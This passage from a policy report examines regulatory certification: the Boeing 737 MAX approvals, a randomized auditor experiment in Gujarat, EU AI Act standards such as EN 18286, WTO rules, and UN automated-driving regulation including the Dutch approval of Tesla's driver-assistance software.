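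Delegation therefore explains only part of the failure. An FAA engineer who received the same fragmented documents might also have approved them. But if the FAA had not delegated the work, its own staff would have followed the design as it changed, without relying on Boeing to decide which changes to mention.

### How other countries relied on the approval

The country that designs an aircraft leads in certifying it, and others "validate" the result. Under the agreement between the EU and the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) closely examined selected features, mainly new or unusual ones, and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017, and EASA followed on 27 March. This approach saves much duplicated work and had served passengers well for decades. Its weak point is the choice of features, because Boeing had not presented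 MCAS as critical to safety and foreign authorities therefore had little reason to select it. Brazil's regulator was unusual in listing MCAS among the differences that pilots should learn about.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. The FAA reminded airlines of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Foreign regulators did not see the analysis at the time. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in the same way, killing 157 people.

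What happened next reversed the usual order:

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX, the first regulator to do so. Indonesia follows. The FAA tells the world that the aircraft is airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia and Britain close their skies to it, then several European governments, then EASA for the whole EU. The FAA says it sees no basis for grounding. |
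| 13 March | Canada acts on satellite tracking data that suggest a link between the crashes. The United States grounds the aircraft a few hours later. |

China and the Europeans grounded the 737 MAX on less evidence than the FAA was asking for. They didn't need permission, because every state controls its own airspace. Countries that had accepted the American certificate could withdraw that acceptance overnight, and once enough of them did, the FAA's decision to let the plane keep flying became hard to defend.

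### The second examination

EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would not accept the repaired 737 MAX on American approval alone. It set four conditions: EASA would approve the design changes itself, without delegation; it would conduct its own wider review; investigators would have to understand both accidents well enough; and crews would need proper training. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, published that October, found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

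The FAA cleared the modified 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, and Brazil followed within days. Canada and EASA waited until January 2021. EASA's pilots had flown the modified aircraft in Vancouver the previous September. Canada and EASA also asked for a procedure that the FAA had not, which lets crews pull a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker, a warning that vibrates the pilot's controls, if a failed sensor sets it off. Boeing promised EASA that it would add another source of data on the angle of the wing. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

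The American and European results differed only slightly, which suggests that the FAA's second review was sound. But because other authorities had lost trust in the FAA, several spent months repeating each other's work. Few countries could have done their own review. Ethiopia and Indonesia, where the crashes happened, had no comparable staff of test pilots and engineers and depended on the larger authorities to re-examine the plane.

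Compensation was simpler than in the PIP case because Boeing was still in business. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in a federal court in Chicago and agreed that families from any country could pursue their claims there.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

PIP chose and paid TÜV, and Boeing chose and paid the staff who signed for the FAA. Two disasters can't show how much the payment matters, because plenty of auditors with the same arrangement have honest clients and do honest work. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and changed the terms on which auditors served.

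Gujarat required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving a factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify any auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

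The sample was all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers drew lots, and about half the factories came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and it could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
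- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules and found that the auditors' reports had been badly wrong. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

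Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly where the pool paid them. Six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other group, and the dirtiest plants had cut their pollution the most.

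Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay without backchecks would leave room for bribes, and backchecks alone would do little while auditors could still win clients with a reputation for leniency. The regulator also mattered because it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the sampled factories the year before, so an honest report could be expensive for a polluter.

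The backcheck is probably the hardest part to copy for AI. Two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from one chimney. A second team could likewise rerun a test for dangerous capabilities on the same version of a model, if the developer gave it the same access. The team would find it much harder to repeat a judgement that a company's risk process is adequate. Random assignment and a central pool would be easier to adopt for audits of frontier developers, although few firms can do these audits yet.

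### What lawmakers changed

Parts of the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, seem to respond to the PIP case. A notified body must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product or from the production line. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices, a comparison TÜV said was too much to ask. National authorities and experts from the Commission and other states jointly inspect the notified bodies. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the business, though the regulation does not explicitly require insurers to pay for harm in every country where a device is sold.

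The stricter rules have been slow to take effect. Too few notified bodies qualified at first, manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. One surprise visit in five years is also unlikely to deter a company that hides its materials only when it expects an audit. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, although the regulation limits shopping around by stopping a company from applying to two bodies at once and making it disclose earlier refusals.

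The US Congress also kept delegation. A law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and bars the FAA from delegating the certification of critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. The FAA now approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who pressure them. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these delegates to sign off a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

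Gujarat's regulator went furthest in changing who picks the auditor. In 2015 it adopted random assignment of auditors for its audit scheme, after the experiment had shown that audits were unreliable when firms chose their own auditors.

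## European standards that give the AI Act its technical content

Like the EU's rules for medical devices, the AI Act states what a product must achieve and leaves private standards bodies to work out the detail. A high-risk AI system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, but the Act doesn't specify a percentage or a test. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has to look outside the Act to learn how accurate its software must be.

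A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, and affects the product's safety, or because its purpose falls in one of eight listed areas, which include hiring, education and law enforcement.

Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that rely on standards for their technical content. For AI, the European Commission has asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes it as the largest committee anyone in the field has seen,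 with hundreds of experts from 35 countries.

### From a request to a legal presumption

A European standard normally goes through six stages before it has legal effect under the Act:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. Experts whom the national standards bodies have appointed write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and have no vote.
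3. The draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment and the national bodies vote.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the law.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and they have to prove otherwise before acting against it. The presumption covers only the requirements listed in an annex to the standard. A company can comply without following the standard, but it must then show that it meets the requirements.

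The Commission can't rewrite a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard. It described the checklist it uses in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, a standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems including a lack of detail. Pouget and Zuhdi had noticed a similar lack of detail a year earlier. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

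### How the law came to wait for its standards

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. After they missed it, the Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August. They missed that deadline too, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

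The first deadline was unrealistic. The Commission itself estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). JTC 21 had less than two years to cover ten subjects, and lawmakers were still changing the Act during the first year.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortened procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the national bodies skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with any comments in the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

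Smith reports heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation and governance. One objection to the shortcut is that if a trade union's expert spots a flaw during the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish the flawed version, and the Commission may cite it before the flaw is corrected in a later edition. CEN-CENELEC answers that the full working groups still see each draft, the enquiry stays open to everyone and the measure is temporary. But comments made during the enquiry may come too late to change the version that first gets legal force.

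Meanwhile, lawmakers postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Parliament passed on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. Its preamble gives the delayed standards as one reason, along with national governments' delays in setting up authorities and certifiers (European Union, 2026).

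Under the regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), duties for systems in the eight listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. The Commission can write substitutes, known as common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

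EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft to public comment on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, and adopted the final text on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records, almost three and a half years after the original request. A week later, the Parliament's timeline still listed the other standards as under development.

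### What EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a company meets this requirement. The Commission examined the international standard and ruled it unsuitable for this purpose because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be the company's own, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

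Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compare the two standards for BSI, the British certifier. They find a large overlap in leadership, planning, staffing and internal review, so a certified company wouldn't start from nothing. The differences are in how each standard treats individual systems:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
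| What the auditor examines | How the organisation governs its AI | Whether the quality system keeps each AI system in line with the Act |
| Testing | General process requirements, plus controls a company can leave out if it gives reasons | Verification and validation of each system |
| Data | Controls a company can leave out if it gives reasons | Required data management procedures |
| After release | Review of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system on the market |
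| Serious incidents | No procedure for reporting to authorities | A procedure for reporting to authorities |

Suppose a test shows that hiring software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could assess this as a risk to its business, record its reasons and have a manager accept the risk. But EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on fundamental rights. Under that standard, the company would need procedures to make the software comply with the Act's rules on bias, even if a manager had accepted the risk.

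EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with only one article of the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore made a bold claim when it announced, "This standard changes everything." The standard governs procedures. It sets no threshold for accuracy and, as Naderi and colleagues point out, it isn't a procedure for assessing a product. Any such thresholds or tests would have to come from the standards on accuracy, robustness, data and cybersecurity, which JTC 21 hasn't finished.

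### A maker of hiring software outside the EU

Suppose a company in India sells software that ranks job applicants, and a retailer in Spain wants to use it. The software is high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It remains high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, according to draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

From December 2027, the Indian company will have to do the following before it sells in Spain:

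- manage the software's risks and examine its training data for bias
- design it to keep logs, allow human oversight and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose
- write technical documentation and instructions for the retailer
- run a quality management system
- appoint a representative in the EU
- sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the software in an EU database.

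After the sale, it must monitor the software and report serious incidents. If it built the software on another company's general-purpose model, the Omnibus requires a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply.

The company checks all of this itself. For hiring software, Article 43 of the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider reviews its own quality system and documentation. The CE mark on hiring software is therefore only the maker's own statement, whereas on PIP's implants it meant that a certifier had read the file. One of the BSI slides, which advertises BSI's testing service, nevertheless says that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system must undergo a third-party assessment. This is wrong for most of the Act's listed uses.

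Spanish authorities can investigate once the software is in use. The maximum fine is the same as in Ireland, but for small companies it is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

#### When the company needs a notified body

Among the eight listed areas, only biometrics can require a notified body. If the Indian company added a feature that estimated applicants' age from video interviews, it could count as biometric categorisation. The company could then assess itself only if it had applied cited standards, or common specifications, covering the relevant requirements. Most of those requirements don't have standards yet, so the company would need a notified body. Manufacturers of regulated products face a similar condition if they want to avoid an outside check. The delay in JTC 21 therefore prevents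 makers of biometric systems from assessing themselves, whereas makers of ordinary hiring software only lose some legal certainty.

An Indian certifier could do a notified body's work only under Article 39 of the AI Act, which requires an agreement between the EU and India. The certifier must also meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Accreditation by India's NABCB would not be enough by itself. The EU's mutual recognition agreements with countries such as Japan and the United States predate the Act and cover listed product sectors.

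It is simpler for certifiers outside the EU to open a subsidiary in a member state. BSI did this in the Netherlands before Brexit ended the status of British notified bodies. With the provider's consent, a notified body may also subcontract some tasks to a firm that meets the same requirements, but the notified body remains responsible for the result.

#### If it sells before December 2027

Article 111, as amended by the Omnibus, exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly later. If the Indian company launches in Spain in June 2027 and leaves the design alone, the high-risk duties never apply to that software, but a competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 must meet all of them. Providers of exempt software intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

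The exemption rewards companies for launching early and then not improving their product. How long it lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates this with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. An exempt product never had a conformity assessment, so the definition fits badly. Few software companies can leave a product unchanged for years, but the provider is the first to judge whether an update ends its own exemption. Data protection and equality law apply to the software whether or not it is exempt.

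### Whether other countries use the European texts

Some countries outside the EU also adopt European standards. CEN's members include the national standards bodies of Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia, and members normally have to publish each European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In Britain, following EN 18286 gives a company no presumption of conformity, because Britain has no AI Act for the standard to support.

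Outside Europe, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 has a long head start over EN 18286. Certifiers in India, Canada and the United States are already accredited for it. Unlike EN 18286, which relies heavily on the AI Act, it does not depend on any country's law. Naderi and colleagues estimated that, for a provider whose systems are not high-risk, auditors could fully assess about 47% of EN 18286's clauses, another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% would have almost no content without the Act's duties. A Brazilian company with no European customers would have much the same difficulty.

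The Brussels effect is probably weak here too. A company applies EN 18286 to a defined set of AI systems, so it can include the ones it sells in Europe and leave out the rest. Some companies will use one quality system for everything because it is easier, but the standard does not require or encourage this.

CEN can also adopt an ISO standard in full under the Vienna agreement between the two bodies. According to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, officials at a Chinese regulator's press conference on 24 November 2026 announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for machine learning, written under Chinese leadership. They said it would be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with EU requirements. Adoption by CEN would not be enough for that, since only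 citation creates a presumption of conformity. China has also published translations of 15 of its national AI standards, some in English and Lao, and plans to adapt 78 more for use abroad.

### What world trade rules require

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to use technical rules as hidden trade barriers. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. They may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or safety. A parallel code for standards bodies lists an insufficient level of protection as a possible reason for departing from an international standard.

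The EU lost a case under this article in 2002, when the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in favor of Peru. EU rules allowed only one European species to be sold as preserved sardines, although an international food standard also accepted other species under a qualified name. The Appellate Body also held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would achieve the regulation's aims.

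A country that challenged EN 18286 would have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could achieve the AI Act's aims. That looks difficult, because the international standard lets a company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk and contains no procedure for reporting incidents to authorities. The EU could also argue that EN 18286 is voluntary. The WTO agreement may not cover the case, because it applies to goods, and recruitment software delivered over the internet may count as a service, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. A ruling might also settle little, since the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019.

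The EU's position is weaker when JTC 21 writes a new standard even though an international one would serve equally well. The Commission says it prefers international standards unless they do not match the Act's requirements. The Act tells standards writers to take account of international standards, but only those consistent with the EU's "values, fundamental rights and interests", and trading partners may find the term "interests" rather broad.

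### Who writes the standards and who can read them

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The ruling made an old complaint about these standards more serious: private organisations write them, mostly behind closed doors, and then sell them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients and make the committee's minutes public.

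The Commission replied that it had no official figures on who the experts represent. It pointed to a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half the experts. This is thin evidence, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients and the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations, so outsiders cannot check the complaint or the reply.

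The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that drafting needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but they don't justify hiding who employs the engineers involved. Other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. But the confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, and a large AI developer could easily spend more than that on JTC 21 alone.

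CEN-CENELEC says its work on AI standards has had the widest participation of any such work in Europe, and cites its workshops, surveys and newsletters as evidence of openness. But its rules allow only participating bodies to see working documents.

The critics have won in court on access to finished standards. The Commission had refused to give two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of standards on toy safety, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. The European Commission (2024) has since repeated that finding in one of its own decisions, but it reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the ruling gives no right to see drafts or minutes. People can read and comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they can't find out which company's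 expert proposed a clause.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would make some 3,650 harmonised standards, out of about 27,000 European standards, free to read online, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*. Standards bodies would lose income from sales, which somebody would have to replace. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the proposal would also set binding deadlines and let the Commission turn to other organisations for urgent or specialised work. CEN and CENELEC could then lose work as well as sales. The Parliament and the Council have yet to approve the proposal.

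The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced the outcome of the AI inquiry on 27 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) places responsibility for transparency on the Commission, although the Commission had argued that CEN and CENELEC held the documents and ran the meetings. The Ombudsman's requests are not binding.

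## Shared vehicle approval and automated driving

An Indian certifier cannot approve AI software for the EU unless the EU and India first sign an agreement. Many governments signed one for cars decades ago. Under this 1958 United Nations agreement, an authority in one member country checks a type of vehicle or part, such as a headlamp, against a shared UN regulation. The other members that apply the regulation must then accept the approval without repeating the tests. The agreement has 62 parties, including Japan, Britain and EU countries, according to CTV News.

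The United States, Canada and China never joined the agreement on shared vehicle approval. They belong to a second agreement, from 1998, under which governments write technical rules together but don't accept one another's approvals. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that once members establish a rule, each is expected to start bringing it into national law. A member that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. A country can therefore vote for a rule and never apply it.

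### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The 1998 agreement suits countries that check cars in different ways. In Europe, a manufacturer needs type approval, which means a public authority examines the design before anyone can sell the car. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, manufacturers in the United States certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall.

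The United States doesn't require regulators to approve driver-assistance software before it is sold, so Tesla could sell its system there. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million American cars for a software update because NHTSA had found that an older system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

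The American method can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, but often only after people have crashed. Type approval can prevent those crashes if the authority runs the right tests. It failed when European authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015.

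### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the first worldwide rules for cars that drive themselves. It voted on the same requirements under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. More than half the parties to the 1958 agreement voted, and they unanimously backed what is now UN Regulation No. 185. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to the 1998 agreement.

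The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task. Some of these systems require a person who is ready to take over when asked, while others need nobody. Older rules cover driver assistance, where a human has to watch the road throughout.

A brake regulation can specify a stopping distance, but no one can list every situation a self-driving car will meet. The new rules therefore rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its argument that the car is safe, and monitoring after sale. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group described the rules this way in a session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

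The manufacturer's argument is called a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, covers the draft that went to the vote and describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the system may drive, such as road type, speed, weather and light. It then identifies the hazards and shows how the design deals with each. For example, to support a claim that a robotaxi will stop for a child who runs out between parked cars at night, the manufacturer might present simulations of many variations, track tests with a dummy and records from public roads.

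Simulations count only if the manufacturer can show they are credible. The authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests if it has doubts. It also reviews the manufacturer's safety management system. This system must cover the car's whole life, from development to use on the road, and undergo regular internal and external audits.

After sale, the manufacturer has to monitor how the system performs, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must also record safety data in a standard format and protect it from tampering, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash.

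The rules require that the system not cause a collision, but they set no maximum crash rate or other numerical threshold. Two competent authorities could therefore read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Such disagreement matters more under the 1958 agreement, where one authority's judgement counts in other countries.

The drafting also needs work. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in October 2026 that some requirements had no matching assessment provisions and that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent. The European Commission has proposed measurable criteria for classifying incidents, which would make it harder for manufacturers to omit serious events from their reports.

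#### When the rules take effect

François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027. Authorities in countries that apply Regulation No. 185 can then start granting approvals. National traffic law will still determine whether a car may drive without a driver.

The UN text does not automatically change American law, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

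China's delegate said in January 2026 that the country had based its own regulation on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China published the mandatory standard, GB 44721, on 30 July. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The 1998 agreement can thus spread a safety norm without requiring any country to accept a foreign approval.

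### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's software

Regulation No. 185 is too new to have a track record, but a recent approval of driver-assistance software shows how the European system handles AI. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and remains legally responsible. Tesla applied to RDW, which examined the system for more than 18 months.

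UN Regulation No. 171 already covered this general kind of driver assistance, but Tesla's system departed from the existing rules. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, lists the main differences. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel away from motorways, and the car could match the speed of surrounding traffic if the speed limit was uncertain. Tesla also used a single end-to-end system, while the rules assumed separate functions for separate tasks.

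RDW dealt with these departures under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation (unrelated to Article 39 of the AI Act). The vehicle article lets an authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. At first, the approval is valid only in the authority's own country. Other EU countries may accept it, and it becomes valid throughout the EU if the member states vote to authorise it. Ford had used the same article for hands-free driving on motorways.

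Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements and reported over 4,500 test scenarios on tracks, according to Electrek (2026). Unlike PIP's certifier, which ran no product tests, RDW also did its own testing, which it describes in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It did more than 1,000 test runs over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving to compare cars with the software to recent Teslas without it, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistics.

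RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026 and told Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is limited evidence of safety, because Dutch traffic causes roughly one death per 200 million kilometres, so ordinary drivers would usually cover 24 million without a death. RDW's statement also doesn't define a relevant incident.

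Independent researchers cannot easily settle the matter, because RDW keeps commercially sensitive material confidential. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined Tesla's own safety study at Reuters' request said it gave no evidence that the system saves lives.

### Who accepted the Dutch approval

Lithuania accepted the Dutch approval in May, and Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had followed by mid-June. In September, Slovenia became the sixth country to allow the system, without testing it, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* reports. Recognition is meant to save small countries the expense of testing, as it does among aviation authorities. By late November nearly a dozen countries had accepted the approval, and Italy was the most populous of them.

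Just Auto reports that an Estonian official admitted to worries about speeding but said Estonia had accepted the system because drivers remain responsible. That is a weak reason, because legal responsibility determines who answers for a crash but doesn't help a driver regain control in time.

Several other countries hesitated. Sweden's Transport Administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed the speed limit. The software let drivers set a maximum speed up to 50% above the detected limit, such as 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Finland wanted to know whether a driver with their hands off the wheel could take over quickly enough on a slippery road, and how the car would overtake on winding two-way roads. France began its own tests of two cars in September, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*.

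Germany did not recognise the Dutch approval either, but it negotiated with Tesla. In October it agreed to support EU-wide approval with a 10% margin over the speed limit, and Tesla offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW approved the lower margin in November, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Countries that withheld acceptance thus helped change the software for Dutch drivers too.

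EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system. Approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had said it would not authorise the system as it stood, but it now plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the vote succeeds, the Commission must adapt the ordinary rules, and other manufacturers could use the same technology after about two years. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and so would the national approvals based on it, the Danish road authority says in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

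### Why cars are easier than general AI

A car is a physical object, so authorities can drive it on a test track and stop it at a border. Governments also register every car, so Traficom could count about 6,500 Finnish cars with the hardware for Tesla's system, 0.24% of the passenger cars in use. No government could count the copies of a language model that anyone can download, or find out which version each user is running.

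Because sales depend on approval, a breach can be expensive. An authority can withdraw the approval or require a recall, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. For 40,000 cars, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. By comparison, a company with €10 billion in turnover would face a fine of up to €300 million for most breaches of the AI Act.

Driving is also a narrow task with an obvious benchmark, the human driver, and a crash usually leaves evidence. A general-purpose model might give medical advice in one conversation and write software in the next, and a person it harms may never trace the harm to the model.

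But even driving differs from place to place. In a published list of questions, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, asked RDW whether it had tested the system in other EU countries and how it knew the software would be equally safe there.

The authorities could also build on decades of shared rules about brakes, steering and crash protection. UN experts prepared 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations to accommodate automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. RDW alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year. Even with this foundation, the automated driving rules took about ten years to write, and regulators of general AI have no comparable tests or experience to build on.

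### Updates after approval

An authority approves one version of the software, but a later update can change how the car drives. In Europe, the authority tests each update before release and can refuse it. An approved update can also make cars already on the road safer, as the lower speed margin should.

End-to-end systems make these checks harder. A single AI model handles everything from recognising a pedestrian to deciding when to brake, so retraining it to handle roundabouts better could also change how it behaves at crossings. The authority then has to repeat many of its tests or rely more on the manufacturer's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such systems also make results hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents hard to find. Japan proposed identifying the problems before amending the rules, so any specific requirements are likely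 to come after Regulation No. 185 takes effect.

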